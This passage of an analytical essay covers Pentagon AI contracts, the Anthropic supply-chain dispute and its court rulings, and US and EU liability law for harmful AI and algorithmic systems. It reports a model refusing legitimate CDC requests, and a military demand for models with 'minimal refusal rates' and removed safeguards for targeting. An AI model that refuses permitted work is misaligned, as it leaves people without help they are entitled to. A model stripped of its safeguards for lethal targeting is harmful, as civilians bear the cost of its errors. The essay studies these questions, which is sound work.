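Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the Defense Department could reveal secrets to people without the right clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. A system that looks up documents can check a user's clearance before opening a file, but a model's weights allow no such check because training mixes what the model learns from a secret report with everything else. The department could train a separate model for each level of clearance, but it would then have less data for each one and more models to test.

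The plan would also make errors harder to explain. As with any model tuned on secret files, most of the vendor's engineers could not open the training data, and the department's staff might know little about the base model. Because the department owns the data, it is responsible for the data's accuracy, but it depends on the vendor to find out how the data affected the model.

Military versions of several companies' models are already in use. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), officials describe trying government-tuned models that had recently arrived on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for general staff. GenAI.mil handles unclassified work, so these are presumably not the models that the March plan described.

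### The 2025 agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfighting. The news site The Intercept sued for the records with help from the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of records, many heavily redacted.

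All four agreements have an information-sharing provision. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI, partly so that the companies can consider them when they develop and release products. The companies brief the Pentagon on what their models can do and comment on its AI strategy. The agreements also provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

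Test datasets can shape a model even if the company never trains on them. Developers usually make several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. If the military's test contains few pictures of civilian vehicles, a version that mistakes buses for armoured cars may score best. The ministry that wrote the test would share responsibility for the choice of that version.

The provision also weakens a vendor's claim to be a mere supplier. Under the agreements, the companies forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that such forecasts serve the companies' interests and that independent assessors should make them instead. A company that helped set the military's strategy and told it which risks to worry about should find it harder to deny any part in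 how the military used the product.

OpenAI signed an amendment for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026. The company agreed to place engineers with the military, including in combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The released documents for Google and xAI have no such section, though this may mean little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

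### "Minimal refusal rates"

According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, another document, contract modification P00003, called for "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A company can train a model to refuse requests by using examples of what it should turn down, and can add separate filters that block requests or answers. It can reduce refusals by training on different examples or removing the filters.

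OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed this wording in a draft, the company had rejected it, and the signed contract did not include it. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing in the released files was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said the document was not final. The Pentagon said none of its active contracts with OpenAI contained the phrase.

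The denials are specific and agree with each other. But neither side has published the final text, and the passage under the same heading in the February amendment is entirely redacted. OpenAI's account shows that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

Government agencies can have ordinary reasons to ask for their own version of a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some of its staff's requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A scientist's question about a dangerous disease can look much like a terrorist's. But Khlaaf thinks the military wording probably meant few or no safeguards.

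If the state orders a vendor to make its model refuse fewer requests, the vendor has a good defence when the model helps with something it would previously have refused, but a weaker one when the change has side effects the state did not ask for. The fine-tuning research showed that training a model for one purpose can change its behaviour elsewhere, and the vendor is well placed to measure this by comparing the model before and after the change.

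### Rights to retrain

In August 2025 the Pentagon published advice for its contracting officers on intellectual property in AI, supplementing a general guidebook from that April. The advice draws on past problems, such as when the Air Force found that it lacked the rights to technical data it needed to maintain its C-17 transport aircraft itself. It tells officers to plan for similar problems with AI, including dependence on one vendor, and to decide early which rights to training data, weights and documentation they need.

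Trope counts nine references to retraining in the supplement's fifteen pages. According to one passage, weights and related data determine the ability to maintain and retrain a model, and to "modify the model's behavior". The supplement does not specify who would do the retraining. It could be the vendor, the Pentagon or a rival company hired by the Pentagon, and who controls the model would depend on that choice. Trope imagines a model that a company built for aerial reconnaissance and that the Pentagon later retrained to pick targets for an armed drone, despite a limit in the original contract.

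The advice gives the Pentagon no rights. In traditional defence contracts, the government's rights to software depend largely on who paid to develop it. The government can do almost anything with software it paid for entirely. If it shared the cost, it can usually use the software for government purposes and pass it to other contractors for that work. For commercial software, it normally gets the seller's usual licence. The big AI companies built their base models with private money for commercial sale, so the Pentagon starts from a weak position. Prototype deals like those of 2025 commonly use flexible agreements that fall outside these rules, so the parties have to negotiate the terms themselves.

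If the Pentagon won the right to retrain a vendor's model, it would take on much of a developer's responsibility. The EU's AI Act applies that principle to a police force that substantially modifies a high-risk system, though it does not cover military models. A state that retrained a reconnaissance model to choose targets would also probably have to conduct a new weapons review, and it could not blame the vendor for errors in a task the vendor never designed the model to do.

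### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how the military could use Claude, not about retraining it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon more uses than ordinary customers, including some offensive hacking and intelligence work. But its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

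In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

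The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding what the military could do within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders in February that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company during an operation if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad.

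Amodei wrote that military decisions belonged to the department and that Anthropic had never tried to limit its technology case by case. He confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had asked about. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two separate laws. Michael told reporters that by September about 90% of the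 department's classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case.

### Two courts on a vendor's influence

The two laws led to two lawsuits. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the Pentagon in August. The other case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., where two of three judges ruled for the Pentagon in September.

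| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did motive matter? | The law covers sabotage and subversion, and Anthropic did not fit | No bad motive required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
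| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to a deployed model. After delivering Claude Gov, the company cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The weights stay fixed until the department installs a new version, which it and its cloud providers test first. A monitor scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The limits on use were only promises in a contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Judge Lin concluded that the designation was based mainly on Anthropic's criticism of the government, which the Constitution protects.

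The appeals court also considered Anthropic's lack of remote access but found it irrelevant. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts, the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the department could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". It read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" a function, whatever the reason, so Anthropic's "noble intentions", which the judges did not doubt, made no difference.

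Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The trade association CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

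The majority's reading seems very broad, since every company that trains a model shapes what it will do. The Pentagon answered that it had lost trust in this company. At the hearing, its lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The department needs regular updates, and a supplier that has refused one use may refuse another when a replacement is hardest to find.

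The rulings interpret differently worded laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. The appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the law before her, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier. But the rulings do conflict over why the Pentagon acted. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Lawfare).

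Neither court had to decide who is accountable for a bad strike. But if a vendor's training gives it enough influence over a model to count as a security risk, it is hard to argue that the vendor has too little influence to be accountable for faults its training caused. Judge Lin's findings limit that responsibility to the model as delivered, because a company that cannot see a prompt or stop an answer has no control over a particular use. According to The Intercept, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren.

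### The limits OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI signed its classified-network deal on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI told The Intercept that the agreement bars using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, the first two restrictions are close to the limits that Anthropic lost its contracts over.

After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add a clause that rules out using the system "intentionally" to spy on Americans at home, in line with existing law. They had not yet formally signed it when Axios published it in *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. Anthropic, by contrast, had wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed a use. It had also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and a ban on intentional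 surveillance would not cover that.

The clause may be stricter than the law on one point, because it prohibits deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial brokers, and American agencies have generally been free to buy such data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use the service without a further change to the contract. The Intercept nevertheless concludes that the agreement as drafted permits any use the government considers legal. Outsiders cannot check either reading against the full text.

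These details affect how much responsibility OpenAI keeps. If its engineers work alongside a command and can see how officers use the model, OpenAI may know about misuse that Anthropic could never have seen, and would then have less excuse for doing nothing. If the contract leaves the government to judge what is lawful, the government is accountable when that judgment is wrong. Much depends on the redacted section on oversight, and Tillipman's objection that such deals lack public debate is especially strong here.

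### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine controls battlefield data that companies and other governments badly want. By late 2024 a Ukrainian system called OCHI, which gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored about two million hours of footage, according to Reuters. In January 2026 the government's defence technology programme, Brave1, opened a "Dataroom" built with the American company Palantir, where approved developers can train and test models, initially for detecting and intercepting enemy drones.

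In March the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukraine would let allies train models too, using millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Developers would work on a platform that doesn't give them direct access to the military's sensitive databases. These terms protect the footage, which could reveal positions and tactics, and they give Ukraine something to bargain with while it depends on its allies for weapons.

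Ukraine controls the model only during training. If a developer leaves with the finished weights, Ukraine can close its platform but cannot remove what the model has learned or check how another army uses it. The Maven team's experience suggests that such checks matter, because a detector trained on snow-covered fields in Donetsk may do badly in a desert town. The army that uses it there knows the new terrain and should test the model on it before relying on the results.

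If Ukrainian analysts had mislabelled civilian vans as military trucks, the army using the model might have no way to find out, because it never sees the files. International law would rarely hold Ukraine responsible for the resulting strike. A state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances of the act, and an honest labelling mistake would not meet that test. The company and the buyer would therefore be wise to ask Ukraine for the labellers' error rates, which it could provide without sharing any footage.

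### What the vendor still answers for

Suppose an army demands a model with no contractual limits and few refusals, installs it on its own network and asks it to help choose targets. The model lists a bus as an armoured vehicle, and a crew fires on it. The army should carry most of the responsibility for this use of the model because it chose the task, removed safeguards that might have stopped the request, and kept the vendor from seeing the request.

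But a vendor with no say over how the army uses a model may still know things about the model that the army does not. It may know that the base model confused large vehicles at dusk in its tests, that a new version reads infrared pictures worse than the last one, or that the training data contained hardly any buses. If the vendor did not tell the army, the army could not have taken this into account, and the vendor should be accountable for not disclosing it, even under a contract that allows any lawful use. If a week of testing would have exposed the fault, the army shares the blame for not testing. When the fault comes from the army's own secret labels, the vendor may have no way of knowing about it.

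Vendors may object that they never freely accepted such terms. After Anthropic's designation, a company that agrees to any lawful use may be doing so to stay in business, as Judge Henderson feared. That is a reason to hold it less responsible for the uses it could not refuse, but not to excuse it from disclosing faults. Disclosure is a small burden, and no government has punished a company for it.

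Anthropic's emails to the Pentagon are an example of such a warning. Amodei explained how the company's models behaved and where they failed, and said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. If the Pentagon had then used Claude for that purpose, it would have been like a police force that lowers a match threshold after its supplier has told it what the effect would be. A vendor could abuse this by warning its customers about everything, so a warning should count only if it is specific enough to act on, such as one that gives the error rate for buses at dusk and the test that produced it.

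## Who pays when the system harms someone?

A vendor's warning may help settle who was at fault, but the arrested man has still spent a night in custody and perhaps lost his job. To recover any money, he has to find a defendant he can sue, prove his case, and get past whatever legal protection that defendant has. Most of the relevant cases are American, so suppose the police force in the invented case belongs to an American city.

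### Suing the police

Governments in the United States have sovereign immunity, so people cannot sue them for money unless the government consents. The federal government gave partial consent in 1946 but kept its immunity for "discretionary" decisions, which involve policy judgment. States and their agencies are generally immune from damages claims in federal court, but cities are not. Someone who sues a city for violating the Constitution must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A serious failure to train officers can count as a policy.

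Individual officers have qualified immunity, which defeats a claim unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. A Kentucky judge denied this protection to a detective in November 2026. Officers who lose rarely pay anything themselves. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz studied payments in civil rights cases against police in dozens of American jurisdictions from 2006 to 2011, and found that officers paid 0.02% of the money and their employers paid nearly all the rest.

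Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a shop's surveillance image of a thief to Williams's driving licence photo. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a photo lineup. Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective, but not the companies behind the software.

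According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective had misled a magistrate by leaving facts out of the arrest warrant application. It also alleged that the city had no policy on face recognition and had not trained its officers in the risks. The claim against the city depended on these policy and training allegations, because the city would not have been liable merely for employing a careless detective.

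In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The settlement prohibits police from arresting anyone solely because of a face match. Police also may not put someone in a lineup because of a match unless they have independent evidence, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*. Face-matching software finds people who look like the suspect, so a witness may well pick the person it found out of a lineup even if he is innocent. The lineup then seems to confirm the match but adds little new evidence.

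Detroit also had to audit every case since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. If the only evidence was a match, or a match and a lineup, police must tell the prosecutor, who may then pass the information to the defence. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, during which the city may not weaken its rules, according to the ACLU (2024).

Williams had at first wanted only an apology and a change of policy. His lawsuit took more than three years to settle, and it did not get him what he wanted most, an end to police use of the technology, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). A settlement is not a precedent, so the man in the invented case could not rely on it in court. But he could take the same approach as Williams, who had to show only that the police lacked good enough grounds to arrest him, not why the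 software had matched his face.

### Michigan's false fraud cases

Suing a state is harder. The people wrongly accused of benefit fraud by Michigan's MiDAS system could not claim damages from the state in federal court, so they sued state officials and three contractors. FAST Enterprises built MiDAS, SAS supplied fraud detection software, and CSG managed the project.

*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan) sets out the claimants' account of how MiDAS worked. The system averaged a person's earnings over each quarter and compared the average with what the person had reported each week. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first two months of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in every one of its 13 weeks. If that person truthfully reported no income in the last month, the system flagged possible fraud.

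The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo learned of the finding against her only when the agency refused her new benefits a year later. She then lost her home. Kristen Mendyk filed for bankruptcy. Khadija Cole received a letter assessing a $29,000 penalty. Between late 2012 and October 2016, the agency's contingency fund grew by about $152 million.

The contractors argued in 2018 that the case could not go on without the state, which had hired them and controlled the system. Judge David Lawson rejected that argument in the same ruling that let the constitutional claims against SAS go ahead. He reasoned that the claimants wanted money for past harm, and that a person harmed by several wrongdoers can sue one of them without suing the rest. That reasoning helps the arrested man, because a vendor cannot end his lawsuit just by pointing to a government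 he is unable to sue.

State officials brought the appeal that led to the federal appeals court's 2019 ruling, though the case is named for SAS, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later explained. The officials sought qualified immunity, but the appeals court denied it on the claim that they had taken people's property without due process. Since 1970, courts had required a hearing before the state cuts off welfare payments, and the judges saw no reason to treat a computer's decision differently. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) notes that no human had taken part in the fraud findings.

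By 2021 SAS was no longer a defendant in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Judge Lawson let the claims against FAST and CSG continue because he found enough evidence that they had caused the harm. But he refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone the system had accused, so only four people remained in the case.

In 2023 the appeals court granted immunity to the last two officials, in an opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The evidence showed that the four plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the system accused them. They had received notices and a chance to appeal, and the state took their money only months or years later. No earlier case had clearly prohibited taking money in those circumstances. Six years after the lawsuit began, the claims against FAST and CSG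 were still pending.

In a separate case, Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, Michigan's highest court ruled in 2022 that the accused could claim damages from the state for violating its constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. The contractors were not parties to that lawsuit, so Michigan's taxpayers paid the settlement.

### The government contractor defence

A vendor that built what the federal government ordered may have its own defence. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia in 1983 but drowned when he could not get out through the escape hatch, which opened outwards against the water pressure. His father sued the helicopter's manufacturer, and a jury awarded him $725,000.

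An appeals court overturned the award. The Supreme Court largely agreed with its reasoning by five votes to four, but sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify how it had weighed the evidence. Choosing a design for military equipment can mean trading safety against combat effectiveness, and the government is immune from lawsuits over such choices. The majority thought that lawsuits against the manufacturer would let courts second-guess the same choices, and that the government would pay for them through higher prices.

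The Court set three conditions for protecting a supplier. The United States must have approved "reasonably precise specifications", the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The defence protects federal interests, so it would not normally cover a city police force's vendor, though some states have similar rules. Courts also disagree about whether it extends beyond military equipment. Suppose federal agents arrested the man, their agency had supplied the photographs, and a court was willing to apply Boyle to the face matcher.

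The Court required precise specifications to ensure that a government officer had considered the disputed feature. The vendor would argue that the photographs and labels were the specification, since they showed the model exactly which faces to treat as the same. They are precise, but an official who sends a million photographs has probably not considered whether the trained model will confuse this man with a burglar.

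Justice Antonin Scalia's examples in the majority opinion also count against the vendor. If the government orders stock helicopters by model number, it has no particular interest in how their hatches open, so the manufacturer has no protection. The same reasoning would apply to a fault in a base model that the agency bought unmodified. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer remains responsible for building it safely. An order to train on a given set of photographs and find the right person in 95% of searches resembles the air conditioner order, because the vendor still decides which photographs to discard, how long to train and what to test.

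By contrast, if officials had seen the error rates and ordered a match threshold of 0.80 in writing, they would have made the kind of choice that Boyle protects. A signature without any real review would probably not be enough. In Trevino v. General Dynamics (1989), an appeals court refused to treat a government employee's signature on a contractor's drawings as approval in itself.

Wrong labels are the hardest case. An agency may order a vendor to use its labels unchanged without knowing that some are wrong. The vendor has then followed orders, but no official has weighed whether to accept the errors. The vendor's defence would be much stronger if the agency had known about the errors and decided that correcting them would take too long.

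An inspector can't check a fine-tuned model's weights against a drawing, as they could a helicopter hatch, so whether the model conforms depends on what the contract specified. If the contract specified only the data and the training method, a vendor that followed them has conformed, however badly the model performs. If it limited false matches to 1% for every ethnic group, a model with a 3% rate for Black women does not conform. A model also fails to conform if the vendor secretly dropped some of the photographs before training it, or if the agency approved an earlier version than the one the vendor installed.

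The condition about warnings removes a supplier's incentive to hide dangers. Without it, a supplier might lose the contract by disclosing a danger but would be safe from lawsuits if it kept quiet. In the invented case, the vendor would have to disclose any test showing more false matches for some groups and any weaknesses it knew of in the base model, unless the agency already knew about them.

But the condition covers only what the supplier actually knew, so a vendor that never measures errors by race has nothing to disclose. The Court rejected a stricter rule that would also have required a supplier that helped with the design to tell the government about safer alternatives. A federal agency can fill this gap by requiring tests in the contract, because a vendor that skipped them would then have failed to conform to the specifications.

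### Contractors that say they followed orders

Boyle concerned equipment, but a vendor that hosts or retrains a model also performs a service, and may rely on an older case, Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co. (1940). In that case, a company built dikes in the Missouri River for the government, and the work washed away about 95 acres of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable for carrying out the government's instructions, as long as the government had the legal power to give them and the company did not exceed them.

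Contractors often called this protection "derivative sovereign immunity", as if it came from the government's own immunity. The Supreme Court rejected that view in February 2026 in GEO Group v. Menocal (reproduced on FindLaw). GEO runs a private immigration detention centre in Colorado. Detainees sued over rules that made them clean common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and that paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO said its government contract authorised the rules, but the trial judge found that GEO had devised them itself.

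The Court held that Yearsley gives a contractor a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued. A contractor that loses the argument before trial therefore cannot appeal until the case is over. Alejandro Menocal sued soon after his detention in 2014, and more than a decade later his case had still not gone to trial. The ruling prevents the vendor from using an early appeal to delay the arrested man's case for years while memories fade and both sides' records disappear.

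In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court limited contractors' protection further in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan, killing five people and permanently disabling Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans and had cleared the man for work. But its investigation found Fluor primarily responsible, because Fluor had let him walk around the base unsupervised and borrow tools that he used to make the bomb.

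The lower courts had dismissed Hencely's lawsuit because it arose from combat. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Boyle protects a contractor only for conduct the government ordered, and nobody had ordered Fluor to leave the man unsupervised. Thomas compared the contract to Scalia's example in Boyle of a government order for an air conditioner.

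After this ruling, a vendor can hardly argue that an order to train on government data also covered its failure to check the data or test the resulting model, because it could have done both while obeying the order. A vendor that the government ordered to remove a safeguard can still use this defence.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent raises a problem that secret training data would make worse. Alito expected Fluor to blame the Army for clearing the bomber, which would mean questioning commanders and demanding sensitive documents. A vendor sued over a bad strike would similarly blame the army's labels, which the government could withhold as state secrets. A judge might then dismiss the case because the vendor could not defend itself fairly. The majority replied to Alito that Congress could write a rule for war zones.

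### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue software companies. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

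If a European police force hired the vendor to fine-tune and host the face matcher, the vendor would be the manufacturer. It would also be liable for defects it introduced in later updates, because the model would still be under its control. A different company that substantially modified the model without the vendor's involvement and then supplied it to police would also count as a manufacturer. That company could escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not changed. It might be able to prove this if its changes were in a separate adapter file, but it would be very unlikely to after ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

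A police force that retrained the model for its own use would probably not count as a manufacturer, because the directive applies to commercial activity. The original vendor could then argue that the defect did not exist when it delivered the model. It is also unclear whether a force would be liable for supplying bad training data. The directive covers defective components, including intangible ones, but it does not treat information as a product.

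The directive also helps claimants who cannot inspect the system. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or a causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. Because a model's errors are hard to trace to their cause, these presumptions could decide many cases.

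However, they would do little for the man in the cell. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover loss of liberty, discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses on their own. Unless a doctor diagnosed a psychological injury, he would have to sue the police under national law or claim compensation under data protection law.

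In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped people prove that a company or user of AI was at fault, including in discrimination cases. It abandoned the proposal in 2025. The remaining rules do more for people injured by an AI system than for people jailed partly because of one.

### Indemnities and caps

Vendors and agencies also try to settle by contract who will pay for a lawsuit. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other party for certain losses, and a liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. Neither affects the rights of anyone who did not sign the contract.

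Suppose a court awards the arrested man $300,000 and holds the police force and the vendor each liable for the full amount. The vendor has agreed to indemnify the force, but only up to twelve months of fees, which are $50,000. If the man collects from the force, the force can recover $50,000 from the vendor and must bear the other $250,000 itself. Without the cap, it could recover the full $300,000. The cap does not reduce the man's award or stop him from collecting all of it from the vendor instead.

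Many American states have moved away from this rule, and defendants there often pay only their own share of the damages. The man's compensation would then depend on how the court divided fault between the force and the vendor, and he would lose the share owed by either one if it was bankrupt or immune. A contract can reduce the risk that the vendor's bankruptcy leaves him unpaid by requiring the vendor to carry insurance.

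Federal agencies generally may not promise money that Congress has not approved, so they usually cannot offer a vendor an unlimited indemnity. An exception from 1958 allows such indemnities for unusually hazardous defence work.

Legislation, unlike a contract, can limit the victim's rights. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the US government can approve an anti-terrorism technology, which caps the seller's liability for harm from a terrorist attack at a set amount of insurance. The EU's directive instead prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person.

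### Should the law protect contractors?

The best argument for Boyle is that a company should not pay for a decision the government made. If officials choose a lower match threshold after seeing what it will do, suing the vendor punishes the wrong party. A vendor that can be sued may also refuse such orders or charge more for them.

Justice William Brennan, who dissented in Boyle, thought the Court had no authority to create this protection, since Congress had considered bills to limit contractors' liability and passed none of them. In response to the argument about prices, he said that contractors who have to pay for injuries have a reason to design safer equipment, which could save the government money. He feared that the defence would protect a company that designed a "death trap" if the official who approved it lacked the expertise to notice the fault.

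Brennan's point about expertise applies more strongly to AI, because an agency often cannot tell from a dataset how a model trained on it will behave. The argument about prices also looks weaker than it did in 1988. As Thomas noted in Hencely, the Defense Department told contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's immunity to protect them from claims over their own conduct. Fluor still took the work in Afghanistan.

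The strongest objection to Boyle is that it can leave nobody to pay. Boyle's father could not sue the government either, because American courts do not allow claims against it for deaths and injuries in the course of military service. When the government and its contractor are both protected, the injured person bears the loss despite having the least say in the decision. Protecting contractors is therefore much easier to defend when the injured person can still sue the government.

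Congress has sometimes directed injured people to sue the United States instead of the people who did the work. It has done this for certain health centres that it funds and for contractors in its atomic weapons testing programme. In the invented case, such a law would spare the man from having to work out whether the agency or its vendor made the mistake, and the government could use its contract to recover money from a careless vendor. But Congress would also have to give up some of the government's immunity. In 1987 an appeals court dismissed claims against the United States by people who said that fallout from the atomic tests had made them ill, partly because deciding how to run the tests was a discretionary function, which the government's immunity covers.
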